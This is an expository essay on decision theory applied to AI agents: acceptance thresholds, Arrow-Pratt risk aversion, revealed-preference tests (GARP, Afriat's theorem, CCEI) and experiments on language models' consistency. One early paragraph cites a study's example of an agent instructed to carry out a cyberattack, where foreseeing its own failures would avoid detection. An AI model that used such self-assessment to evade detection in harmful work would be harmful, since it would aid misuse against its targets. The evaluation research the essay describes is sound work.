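# Inferring an AI agent's risk attitude from the tasks it accepts and declines

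## A paid task as a gamble

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works for a person or firm with little supervision. Some agents may turn work down. Suppose a firm offers such an agent $1 to write a Python function that passes every test, but charges it $1 if the function fails any of them. The agent gets one attempt. If it declines, it neither gains nor loses money. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, made offers on these terms to a range of language models. This simple offer can illustrate most of the theory that economists use to study attitudes to risk.

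The firm is the principal, the task is a delegated task, and the $0 the agent gets by declining is its outside option. The stakes are the gain G and the loss L, here $1 each. The agent's success probability, meaning its actual chance of completing the task, matters just as much, but the offer doesn't include it. An analyst can estimate it by having the agent attempt the task many times, or from the agent's record on similar tasks. Over many offers, an agent that accepts only the tasks it almost always completes looks cautious, and one that accepts nearly everything looks bold.

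Several groups want to know whether those appearances are right. Someone who chooses an agent to bid for contracts or buy supplies on her behalf may want it to take the risks she would take herself. Evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, want to predict what an agent will do when failure has serious consequences. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent instructed to carry out a cyberattack: a failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that can tell in advance when it will fail has greater potential for misuse. Researchers who propose making AIs risk-averse as a safeguard, as in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), would naturally start by measuring how risk-averse present systems already are. All of them need to know why an agent refuses a task as well as whether it does. A cautious agent may grow choosier as the stakes rise, while one that merely underrates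 its own skill may change its answers as soon as it sees its record.

### The break-even chance

A gamble, in the economist's sense, is any option whose outcome depends on chance. Accepting the coding contract is a gamble with two outcomes. Its expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the chance of success, that comes to

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

At p = 0.7 and $1 stakes, the expected value is $0.70 − $0.30 = $0.40 per contract, so a hundred such contracts would earn about $40.

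A risk-neutral agent looks at nothing but expected value. It accepts whenever the expression above is at least zero, the value of its outside option, and a line of algebra turns that condition into

p ≥ L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the agent's acceptance threshold, the lowest success probability at which it takes the offer. The threshold is 0.5 for a $1 gain against a $1 loss. For a $3 gain against a $1 loss it is 0.25, so a risk-neutral agent should take tasks it expects to fail nearly three times out of four. For a $1 gain against a $3 loss it is 0.75.

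The same rule applies to betting. Whelan (2026), in *Risk Aversion and Betting Decisions*, models bettors who accept a bet when p, their estimate of the chance of winning, multiplied by the decimal odds exceeds 1. Decimal odds are the total payout per unit staked, including the stake, or (G + L)/L in the notation above. Whelan's bettors therefore bet when p exceeds L/(G + L). Their estimate may differ from the true frequency of wins.

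### Utility and risk aversion

Many people would refuse to toss a coin for a month's salary even if the coin slightly favoured them. Expected value cannot represent that preference, because it counts a dollar lost and a dollar won as equal and opposite. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the richer someone is, the less each additional coin is worth to them. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, which makes it worth 10,000 ducats on average. Bernoulli held that it makes sense for a rich man to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats, but not for a pauper.

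Utility is the number that takes the place of money in the calculation. Write u(w) for the utility that an agent attaches to wealth w. Barkan and colleagues take w to be the agent's net profit on the contracts so far, and the same reading will serve here. The expected utility of accepting is then

p × u(w + G) + (1 − p) × u(w − L),

and an agent that maximises expected utility accepts when this is at least u(w). Decision theorists today mostly treat utility as a measure of preference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, where Bentham and Mill had meant pleasure or happiness. To draw a utility curve for a language model is therefore to summarise which gambles it would take. Whether the model enjoys anything is a separate matter.

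Take an agent for which losing the dollar costs four units of utility and winning a dollar adds one. At a success probability of 0.7 the expected utility of accepting exceeds that of declining by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. The agent declines, although the contract would earn it 40 cents on average. At 0.8 the two terms cancel and the agent is indifferent, so 0.8 is its threshold. Multiplying every utility by ten, or adding seven to each, would leave that threshold where it is: a utility scale has no natural unit and no natural zero. What counts is the ratio between the gaps. If t stands for the threshold, the condition for indifference rearranges to

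t / (1 − t) = [u(w) − u(w − L)] / [u(w + G) − u(w)].

The left-hand side is the threshold expressed as odds, and the right-hand side is the utility at risk divided by the utility on offer, here 4/1.

An agent is risk-averse if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Under expected utility theory, such an agent's utility curve flattens as wealth grows, so losing a given amount lowers its utility more than gaining the same amount raises it. When a task's possible gain and loss are equal, the lowest probability of success at which the agent accepts the task shows its risk attitude. A threshold above 0.5 indicates risk aversion, and one below 0.5 indicates risk seeking.

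### From a threshold to a coefficient

Comparing agents calls for a measure of how sharply the curve bends. The second derivative of utility, u″, gives the bend, but its size depends on the arbitrary unit of utility. Dividing by the slope u′ removes the unit and leaves the Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion:

A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w).

Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970, *Another Type of Risk Aversion*) credit John Pratt (1964, *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*) with showing that this ratio measures risk aversion locally, around a given level of wealth. Kenneth Arrow approached the measure through a bet much like the coding contract, with an equal chance of winning or losing a fixed sum. An agent's probability premium is how much the chance of winning must increase before it will accept the bet. For a small stake s, approximating the utility curve near w by its slope and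 curvature gives an acceptance threshold of roughly 1/2 + A(w) × s/4. The threshold rises further above one half as the agent's risk aversion or the stake increases.

For larger stakes the approximation breaks down, and an analyst has to assume something about the whole curve. The simplest assumption is constant absolute risk aversion: the coefficient has the same value, a, at every level of wealth. The curve u(w) = −exp(−aw), with a above zero, has this property. Put it into the indifference condition with equal stakes of s dollars. The utility at risk is exp(−aw) × [exp(as) − 1], and the utility on offer is exp(−aw) × [1 − exp(−as)]. Wealth cancels, the ratio of the brackets is exp(as), and taking logarithms gives

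ln[t / (1 − t)] = a × s.

The log-odds of the threshold equal the coefficient a times the stake. An agent that accepts a $1 contract only if its success probability is at least 0.8 has threshold odds of 4, so a = ln 4, or about 1.39 per dollar. In *Risk and Probability Premiums for CARA Utility Functions*, Babcock, Choi and Feinerman (1993) derived an equivalent formula for economists who model farmers' decisions. Their formula uses the probability premium (here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3) instead of the threshold.

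A coefficient of 1.39 is easier to understand in terms of money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent considers exactly as good as the gamble. With a 0.9 chance of success, the $1 contract has an expected value of 80 cents, but its certainty equivalent for this agent is only about 34 cents. The 46-cent difference is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines as the most an agent would give up to avoid the risk. The same agent would pay about 54 cents to avoid a fair coin toss in which it wins or loses $1.

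Higher rewards do little to make such an agent accept a task. With a $3 gain against a $1 loss, its threshold is about 0.75, while a risk-neutral agent would accept at 0.25. However large the gain, the threshold never falls below 0.75, because the curve flattens and extra money is worth little to this agent.

The coefficient also depends heavily on the stake, as the formula implies. The middle column of the table fixes the coefficient at ln 4, and the last column fixes the threshold at 0.8.

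| Stake each way | Threshold if a = ln 4 | Coefficient if the threshold is 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.10 | 0.53 | 13.9 |
| $0.50 | 0.67 | 2.77 |
| $1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| $2 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| $5 | 0.999 | 0.28 |

A risk-aversion coefficient is therefore nearly meaningless unless the stake is also reported. Babcock and colleagues cite published values ranging from 0.000000921 to 0.538. They calculate that a person with a coefficient of 0.0001 would be strongly averse to a bet with equal chances of winning or losing $10,000, and would pay 43% of the stake to avoid it. The same person would pay only 5% of the stake to avoid a $1,000 bet.

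If every stake is the same size, the coefficient is just the threshold in other units, and any threshold between 0 and 1 yields one. Changing the stakes makes it possible to test whether the coefficient is constant. If it is, an agent with a threshold of 0.8 at $1 should have a threshold of 0.94 at $2. Over a wide range of stakes, the assumption looks implausible. At $100, the same agent would refuse any contract on which its chance of failure was more than about 1 in 10^60. Babcock and colleagues warn against assuming a constant coefficient when stakes differ greatly. Other economists have argued against expected utility theory as a whole using similar calculations, in which modest caution over small sums implies absurd caution over large ones. *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* replies that their conclusion holds for only one expected utility model. The critics' calculations assume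 that people add a gamble's payoff to the wealth they started with. For a language model, the analyst has to choose even the starting wealth, and a running total of contract profits is one convention among several.

### What the inference assumes

The algebra holds for any agent whatever. To get from the answers of a particular AI agent to its attitude to risk, an analyst needs four premises:

1. The agent's choices are consistent with one another.
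2. The choices maximise expected utility.
3. The analyst uses the probabilities that the agent acted on.
4. The stated payoffs are what the agent responds to.

Therefore, the agent's acceptance threshold reveals its attitude to risk.

Consistency is the weakest requirement on an agent's choices. An agent that accepts a contract in one session and declines the identical contract in the next, when nothing else has changed, has at best an imprecise threshold for accepting work. The standard economic test for consistency is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, but an agent can pass it without being an expected-utility maximiser. *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory* (Echenique, 2019) surveys how economists have to strengthen the axiom for it to capture expected utility.

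The premise about expected utility therefore needs separate support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) breaks expected utility into components, including a utility function and a probability function, and lists risk aversion among the phenomena that have prompted alternative theories. In the coding contract, an agent with a straight utility curve could still require a chance of 0.8 if it gave extra weight to the worse outcome. The agent would be cautious, but the log-odds formula would wrongly imply that its caution came from a bend in its utility curve.

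Delegated tasks, such as coding contracts, differ from the lotteries used in economics laboratories because nobody supplies the probabilities. Economists call this uncertainty, and use "risk" for cases where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die. Under uncertainty, Echenique writes, the probabilities "form part of the preferences" that the analyst is trying to explain. The agent has to judge its own chances, and at least three numbers could stand for p: its actual success probability; its stated confidence, which is the figure it reports when asked; and its acted-on probability, which is the figure that best accounts for its decisions. The threshold formula requires the acted-on probability, which no one observes directly. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of some class of tasks, acts as though its chance were 50%, and is just willing to accept a task that gains it $1 on success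 and loses it $1 on failure. The agent is risk-neutral, but an analyst who puts its actual success rate into the formula will assign it a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.39.

The derivation assumes that nothing is at stake except the dollar gained or lost. A person offered the contract could spend the dollar, but a language model sees a figure in a prompt, and may give it less weight than the wording of its instructions or a habit from training of attempting whatever a user asks. Such an agent would still accept some tasks and decline others, and the formula would still produce a coefficient from those choices, even though they would partly reflect these other influences rather than its attitude to risk.

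## What the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference tests

The first of the four premises is that an agent's choices are consistent with one another, and an analyst can check this without knowing any probabilities. Economists usually do so with a budget experiment. The agent receives a sum of money and a list of prices, decides how much of each good to buy, and then does the same at other prices. In experiments on risk, the goods are securities. A unit of A pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and a unit of B pays $1 if it lands tails. The bundle (2, 4), two units of A and four of B, is a gamble that pays $2 on heads and $4 on tails.

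### What a purchase reveals

If an agent buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost the same or less, economists call x "directly revealed preferred" to y, because the agent chose x when it could have bought y. If y was strictly cheaper, the preference is strict, because the agent could have bought y and spent the change on a little more of everything. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z, even if the agent could not afford z when it bought x. Adding all such indirect preferences to the direct ones gives the transitive closure of the relation.

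The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any cycle in which x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, and y is strictly directly revealed preferred to x.

Two purchases are enough to violate the axiom. When A costs $1 and B costs $2, an agent spends $10 on 2 units of A and 4 of B, or (2, 4). It could have bought (4, 2) for $8. When A costs $2 and B costs $1, it spends $10 on (4, 2), although (2, 4) would have cost $8. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the reverse.

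Two related axioms are older than GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces them to Paul Samuelson in 1938 and Hendrik Houthakker in 1950. Samuelson's weak axiom compares purchases only two at a time, so it can miss longer cycles. For example, an agent with $2 to spend each time might first buy a kilo of rice at $2 when beans cost $1 and lentils $3. Next it buys a kilo of beans at $2 when lentils cost $1 and rice $3. Finally it buys a kilo of lentils at $2 when rice costs $1 and beans $3. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together the three form a cycle in which the agent chooses rice over beans, beans over lentils, and lentils over rice. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that with only two goods, the weak axiom catches everything that GARP does.

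Houthakker's strong axiom detects long cycles but doesn't allow indifference, since it treats each purchase as strictly better than every other bundle the agent could have afforded. That is too strict for a study of risk. If the coin is fair and both securities cost $1, a risk-neutral agent with $10 is indifferent to how it divides the money, and may put all of it on heads one day and all of it on tails the next. Those two purchases violate the strong axiom but satisfy GARP.

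### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains it. To explain the purchases, a function must give each bundle the agent bought at least as much utility as any other bundle the agent could have afforded at the time.

One half of the proof shows that an agent that maximises an increasing utility function satisfies the axiom. Each bundle in a chain of revealed preferences gives such an agent at least as much utility as the next, and more if the preference is strict. A cycle containing a strict preference would therefore give some bundle more utility than itself, which is impossible.

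For the other half, number the purchases and write xₜ for the bundle bought at prices pₜ. Afriat's condition is that there is a utility number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ).

λₜ converts dollars into utility at purchase t. If bundle s would have cost $2 less than the bundle the agent bought at t, its utility must be lower by at least 2λₜ. In the two-purchase violation above, this gives u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

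If the purchases satisfy GARP, suitable numbers uₜ and λₜ always exist. Dziewulski and colleagues construct them one after another, working down from the top of the agent's revealed ranking. Each purchase t then defines a sloping plane, whose height at any bundle x is uₜ + λₜ × (cost of x at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ). The utility of x is the height of the lowest plane at x. This utility function rises with quantities because every plane does, and it is concave because the minimum of a set of planes is always concave. Any bundle that was affordable at purchase t has a height of uₜ or less on plane t, so its utility can't exceed that of xₜ, which is exactly uₜ.

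The word "increasing" is essential to the theorem because a utility function that gives every bundle the same value makes every choice optimal, and so explains any set of purchases. Concavity adds no further test, because whenever an increasing utility function explains a set of purchases, an increasing concave one does too. Nor does the theorem imply that a consistent agent is risk-averse. Afriat's function ranks whole bundles, and a concave ranking of bundles is compatible with the straight utility-of-money curve of a risk-neutral agent.

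### Scoring near misses

Few people satisfy GARP perfectly over a long experiment, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a mistake of a few cents from thoroughly inconsistent choices. The usual remedy is the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, which Afriat introduced in the early 1970s. It shrinks every budget to a fraction e of what the agent spent, and counts the chosen bundle x as revealed preferred to y only if y fits within the smaller budget. As e falls, fewer revealed preferences remain, and the cycles that violate GARP disappear. The CCEI is the highest e at which no violation remains.

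In the two-purchase example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of what the agent spent. At any e above 0.8, both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At 0.8, each rejected bundle costs exactly the reduced budget rather than strictly less, so the violation disappears and the CCEI is 0.8. If the coin is fair, (2, 4) and (4, 2) are the same gamble with the sides of the coin swapped, so the agent paid $10 for something it could have had for $8.

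A trader could exploit the same inconsistency. He buys (4, 2) for $8 at the first prices and sells it to the agent for $10 at the second, then does the reverse with (2, 4), and ends up with $4 of the agent's $20. Some economists prefer to score violations by this "money pump". One advantage, described in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026), is that it detects violations that the CCEI misses because of exact ties. Suppose an agent buys (4, 6) when both securities cost $1, so (6, 4) would also have cost $10. Later, at prices of $2 and $1, it buys (6, 4) for $16 when (4, 6) would have cost $14. That violates GARP. But the slightest shrinking of the first budget puts (6, 4) out of reach and breaks the cycle, so the CCEI is 1, a perfect score. Andrews proves that the problem all but disappears if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget,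 because exact ties then have probability zero.

### How easily random choices pass

Passing a GARP test means little if an agent choosing at random would probably pass too. Economists therefore measure the test's power by how often such an agent would fail. For the two budgets in the example, it would fail one time in nine. A failure requires choosing a point in the one-third of the first budget line that leans furthest towards the more expensive security, and also in the matching third of the second line.

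The test is harder to pass with more budgets but, surprisingly, easier with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which about 82% of all possible choices satisfy GARP when there are two goods, and about 95% do when a third is added. They prove that, for a fixed number of budgets, the passing share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and don't become extreme. This happens because a cycle requires at least one bundle weighted heavily towards goods that were cheaper at the other prices, and random spending over many goods is almost always too evenly spread for that. In simulations with price variation modelled on household grocery data, more than 90% of random choosers pass with nine goods and ten budgets. With fifty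 budgets, the passing share reaches 95% by twenty goods.

### Language models in the budget experiment

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT and is now several generations old. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two commodities 25 times, at randomly generated prices. In the risk version, the commodities were securities like A and B. In the other three versions, they were money today or in a month, money for oneself or for a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and gave the same decisions to 347 people from a representative American sample.

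In the risk version, the model made no GARP violations in 95 of the 100 runs. The test is hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on these budgets. Chen and colleagues then changed how the choices were presented. One variation quoted prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units". Another had the model pick one of 11 bundles from the budget line instead of any point on it. The table gives the average CCEI.

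| Choice | GPT-3.5, original format | People, original format | GPT-3.5, prices inverted | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or other | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Inverting the prices doesn't change what the agent can afford, so a decision maker with settled preferences would not react to it. People also became less consistent, but their consistency fell less than the model's. Chen and colleagues declined to estimate a utility function for GPT-3.5 under either variation because its choices were so erratic that they had little reason to think one existed.

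Their explanation is that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" for unfamiliar prices and "all or nothing" for a list of options. But an agent that always splits its points evenly satisfies GARP perfectly, so that habit would lower the score only if the model followed it some of the time. With the list of options, part of the drop may come from the format. Afriat's theorem assumes that the agent can buy any quantity, and a sensible agent can violate GARP when it can't. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a shopper who can buy only whole units and likes two goods equally. With $3 to spend, she may buy one unit of the first good at $3 when the second costs $2, and later buy one unit of the second at $3 when the first costs $2. She gains nothing by saving the dollar, because it would not buy another unit.

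Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, faced the same difficulty when testing 39 models on moral trade-offs, such as honesty against compassion. In each of 161 rounds, each model picked one of 100 possible sets of answers to five questions. Because a short menu may leave out the answer a consistent model would want, Seror did not require perfect consistency. He instead compared each model's score with the scores of random choices from the same menus. Seven models beat at least 95% of the random choosers, whereas about two would be expected to do so if all 39 answered at random. The test could not distinguish the other 32 from random choosers at that level. Most of the models are now old, and the result is more useful for showing how much consistency depends on the subject than for judging any current system.

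The role a model is told to play can also affect its scores. GPT-3.5's scores hardly changed when Chen and colleagues told it to decide as an elderly person or a young child. Andrews, however, cites a 2025 study by Wen in which personas such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP. Rawat concludes from the literature that such tests are useful for diagnosing a trained system in a given setting, but don't show that it has a stable utility function. That seems right, at least for the models tested so far. A principal who wants to know how an agent treats risk would therefore need to run the consistency check in the same format as the offers the agent will face.

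### Training with GARP

If consistency varies this much, developers might try to train models to be more consistent. Andrews proposes penalising a model by 1 − CCEI during training. A developer would generate budget problems automatically, collect the model's answers and compute the penalty, with no need for human labels or correct answers. The batches would include the same problem in several wordings, to penalise the weakness Chen and colleagues found, where a model changes its choice when the prices are quoted differently. Andrews doesn't train a model with this method. He suggests that it may detect inconsistency better in richer settings than two goods and 25 budgets, because a language model can answer far more questions than a person. By Crawford and Tian's result, the gain would have to come from the additional budgets, as additional goods would weaken the test.

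Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that somebody has to choose the penalty's weight, that the penalty may disrupt training in unexpected ways, and that the CCEI is itself sensitive to the design of the experiment. They instead put GARP into the training data for Amazon's Chronos-2, which forecasts time series and is not a language model. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers, each with 50 purchases of three goods, by drawing purchases at random and discarding any that would have created a GARP violation. After fine-tuning on these histories, the model predicted the choices of 154 real people in a portfolio experiment with 31% less error one step ahead and 17–18% less error over five to fifteen steps.

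Only 20 of those 154 people satisfied GARP, so the training helped predict the choices of people who were only roughly consistent. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from GARP, because Aguiar and Kashaev compare the tuned model with the untuned one and with random guesses, but not with a model tuned on artificial shoppers who break the axiom. Some of the improvement may have come from training on examples of how purchases respond to a fixed budget. Better forecasts of other people's choices also don't show that the model's own choices became more consistent.

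### What a perfect score leaves open

Several very different agents would score exactly 1 in the coin experiment. The table lists four simple rules, with a utility function that explains each one. In the table, a and b are the units of A and B the agent holds, and the last column assumes the agent knows the coin is fair.

| Rule | Utility function | Apparent attitude to risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
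| Put everything on heads, whatever the prices | a | Reckless |
| Put everything on the cheaper security | a + b | Neutral or risk-seeking |
| Buy equal numbers of units | the smaller of a and b | Extremely cautious |
| Spend half the money on each | ln a + ln b | Moderately cautious |

An agent may put everything on heads because it is sure the coin will land heads, because it values a dollar more when the coin lands heads, or because the heads security comes first in the prompt. GARP can't distinguish between these reasons. Chen and colleagues recognized that an agent might score high by putting nearly everything on one security, so they checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a security as its relative price rose. It did, with an average rank correlation of −0.984 between relative price and relative quantity in the risk version. This rules out an agent that backs one side regardless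 of price, but not one that mechanically spends half its money on each security, which would have a correlation of −1.

The same problem affects training. A model could reduce Andrews's penalty to zero by adopting any rule in the table, so the penalty would not favour the cautious rules over the reckless one. Andrews says that a fully coherent model may have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function, and that developers would need other training signals for those.

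### Accepting and declining

A delegated task gives the agent a single offer to accept or decline, as with the coding contract, rather than a budget line to choose from. If the agent accepts, it reveals that the offer is at least as good to it as the outside option, and if it declines, that the outside option is at least as good as the offer.

Suppose that each offer appears once, always against the same outside option of $0. The only revealed preferences are then for accepted offers over the outside option and for the outside option over declined offers. A cycle would have to include an accepted offer, but nothing is revealed preferred to an accepted offer. GARP therefore holds for every possible pattern of answers. An agent passes even if it accepts a task it completes 10% of the time and declines one it completes 90% of the time, at the same stakes. Its answers fit a utility function that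 assigns 1 to every accepted offer, 0 to the outside option and −1 to every declined offer.

Repeating offers adds less than one might expect, because if an agent accepts an offer on Monday and declines it on Tuesday, the analyst can call it indifferent. In the budget experiment, strict preferences came from prices, because a cheaper bundle left money over and more money is better. A yes-or-no offer has no such margin, so unless the analyst assumes something about which outcomes are better, a constant utility function again explains every choice.

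The notion has to come from outside the choices. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a version of GARP, due to Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2017), that lets the analyst specify an ordering which any acceptable utility function must respect. For gambles the natural ordering is first-order stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of paying more than a given amount is at least as high for every amount, and higher for some amount. This version can expose a mistake in a single purchase. The agent that paid $10 for (2, 4) could have had (4, 3) for the same money. If the coin is fair, (4, 3) dominates (2, 4), because both pay $4 half the time, and the rest of the time (4, 3) pays $3 while (2, 4) pays $2. Ordinary GARP misses this mistake because it doesn't take the coin's probabilities into account.

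For offers with the same stakes, the ordering ranks a higher success probability as better. Suppose an agent accepts a $1 contract at a success probability of 0.6 and declines one at 0.8. Accepting reveals that the 0.6 contract is at least as good as $0, and declining reveals that $0 is at least as good as the 0.8 contract. The 0.8 contract is strictly better than the 0.6 contract by assumption, so these preferences form a cycle with a strict link. To avoid all such cycles, the agent must never decline an offer that is better than one it accepts, which means it must accept every offer above a single threshold and decline every offer below it.

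This version of the test is demanding. With ten offers at ten different success probabilities, only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns pass, one for each place the threshold could fall. An agent that flips a coin for each offer passes about 1% of the time. But a coin-flipper may be the wrong benchmark for a language model, which may tend to say yes. An agent that ignores the odds and accepts each offer with 90% probability passes about 39% of the time, and one that accepts everything always passes. To learn anything about an eager agent, the analyst needs many offers, including some that a sensible agent would refuse.

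When an agent's choices nearly pass the test, its risk attitude can still be unclear. Suppose an agent is offered $1 contracts with success probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and accepts those at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. A single mistake explains the violation, but it could be either accepting at 0.3 or declining at 0.5. If accepting at 0.3 was the mistake, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the agent looks neutral or cautious. If declining at 0.5 was the mistake, the threshold lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the agent is risk-seeking. Only more offers around 0.3 and 0.5 would show which is right. The analyst also has to rank the tasks by the probabilities the agent itself used, because otherwise a consistent agent that misjudges which of two tasks is easier will seem inconsistent.

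When the stakes vary, dominance still restricts the thresholds slightly. Raising the gain alone can't raise a consistent agent's threshold, and raising the loss alone can't lower it. But if both double, as between a $1 contract and a $2 contract, neither offer dominates the other at a given success probability short of certainty, so the test allows any pair of thresholds. An agent that requires a success probability of 0.8 at $1 stakes but only 0.55 at $2 stakes passes, although no risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would lower its threshold as the stakes rose.

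## From consistent choices to a utility curve

A perfect GARP score can't show that an agent maximises expected utility, because GARP doesn't use the odds. Testing that second premise requires the probabilities, and the clearest tests use gambles whose odds the agent knows.

### What expected utility adds

In the coin experiment, if π is the probability of heads, expected utility theory values a units of the heads security A and b units of the tails security B at

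π × u(a) + (1 − π) × u(b).

GARP allows any increasing function of a and b, but this one is much more restrictive. Each outcome has its own term, weighted by its probability, and the same curve u applies to both. The value of another dollar on heads therefore can't depend on what the agent would get on tails. This is a form of the independence condition, which *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* illustrates with a coin toss between two holidays, where adding travel money to one holiday should make the whole gamble better.

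Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, describe a pattern of purchases that passes GARP but no expected-utility maximiser would make. Here is a numerical example of that pattern, using a fair coin.

| Purchase | Price of A | Price of B | Bundle bought | Affordable alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 | $2 | (4, 4) for $12 | (6, 3) for $12 |
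| 2 | $2 | $1 | (6, 6) for $18 | (4, 10) for $18 |
| 3 | $5 | $2 | (3, 10) for $35 | (4, 6) for $32 |

Because the coin is fair, the probabilities cancel. The first purchase implies 2u(4) ≥ u(6) + u(3), and the second implies 2u(6) ≥ u(4) + u(10). Adding the two and cancelling gives u(4) + u(6) ≥ u(3) + u(10), so (4, 6) must be at least as good as (3, 10). But in the third purchase the agent took (3, 10) when it could have had (4, 6) and $3 in change, so no increasing utility curve is consistent with all three purchases.

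### The portfolio formula

If an agent does maximise expected utility, its holdings show how sharply its curve bends. A dollar spent on A buys 1/p_A units, where p_A is the price of A, and raises expected utility by π × u′(a)/p_A. A dollar spent on B raises it by (1 − π) × u′(b)/p_B. At the best affordable bundle that contains some of each security, the two must be equal, or the agent could gain by moving a dollar across. That gives the first-order condition

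π × u′(a) / [(1 − π) × u′(b)] = p_A / p_B.

To express risk aversion as a number, the analyst has to choose a family of utility curves. For portfolios the usual choice is constant relative risk aversion, u(w) = w^(1−r)/(1−r), which becomes ln w when r is 1. Its Arrow-Pratt coefficient is r/w, so absolute risk aversion falls as wealth grows while r stays the same. The family suits portfolios, whose payoffs are never negative, but not a coding contract that could leave the agent with negative wealth.

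The slope of this curve is w^(−r). Substituting it into the first-order condition and taking logarithms gives

ln(a/b) = (1/r) × [ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln(p_B/p_A)].

The bracket adds the log-odds of heads to the log of the inverse price ratio, and 1/r determines how strongly the agent's holdings respond to that sum. A very cautious agent, with a large r, holds nearly equal amounts at almost any prices. As r approaches zero, the holdings become more lopsided. At zero the formula no longer applies, and the agent puts everything on the security with the higher expected payoff per dollar. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which uses the same family of curves to model betting, calls this the "all-in" rule.

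The table shows what an agent with r = 2 and $10 to spend would buy if the probability of heads were 0.6.

| Price of A | Price of B | Units of A | Units of B | ln(p_B/p_A) | ln(a/b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1 | 5.51 | 4.49 | 0 | 0.20 |
| $1 | $2 | 4.64 | 2.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| $2 | $1 | 3.17 | 3.66 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

An analyst who saw only the first row and didn't know the odds could not recover r, because an agent with r = 1 that puts the chance of heads at 0.55 would buy the same bundle as one with r = 4 that puts it at 0.69. With the other two rows, the analyst can recover both r and the odds. Plotted against ln(p_B/p_A), the values of ln(a/b) lie on a straight line with a slope of 0.5, so r = 1/0.5 = 2. The line's intercept is 0.203, and dividing that by the slope gives 0.405, the log-odds of a 0.6 chance.

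The probability recovered this way is the acted-on probability. When the experimenter has announced the odds, comparing them with this probability shows whether the agent believed them. The comparison assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the agent on heads as on tails. An agent that believed the coin was fair but valued a dollar 1.5 times as much on heads would produce the same line. Accept-or-decline offers have no prices, so the experimenter must vary the stakes instead.

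### Testing for expected utility without choosing a curve

If an agent's purchases don't fit the portfolio formula, the agent may not be maximising expected utility, or its utility curve may have a different shape from the one the formula assumes. Nonparametric tests avoid this ambiguity because they check whether any utility curve could explain the purchases.

The older tests consider only risk-averse curves. Echenique describes one by Kubler, Selden and Wei (2014), in which the analyst first divides each security's price by the probability that it pays. A risk-averse agent never holds more of the security with the higher adjusted price. To compare across purchases, the analyst pairs larger holdings with smaller ones, using each purchase equally often on either side, and multiplies the ratios of their adjusted prices. The product can't exceed 1, because a dollar adds less utility where the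 agent already has more.

The three purchases that violated expected utility also fail this test. The pairs are 6 units of A in purchase 2 with 4 of A in purchase 1, 10 units of B in purchase 3 with 6 of B in purchase 2, and 4 units of B in purchase 1 with 3 of A in purchase 3. Their price ratios are 2/1, 2/1 and 2/5, which multiply to 1.6.

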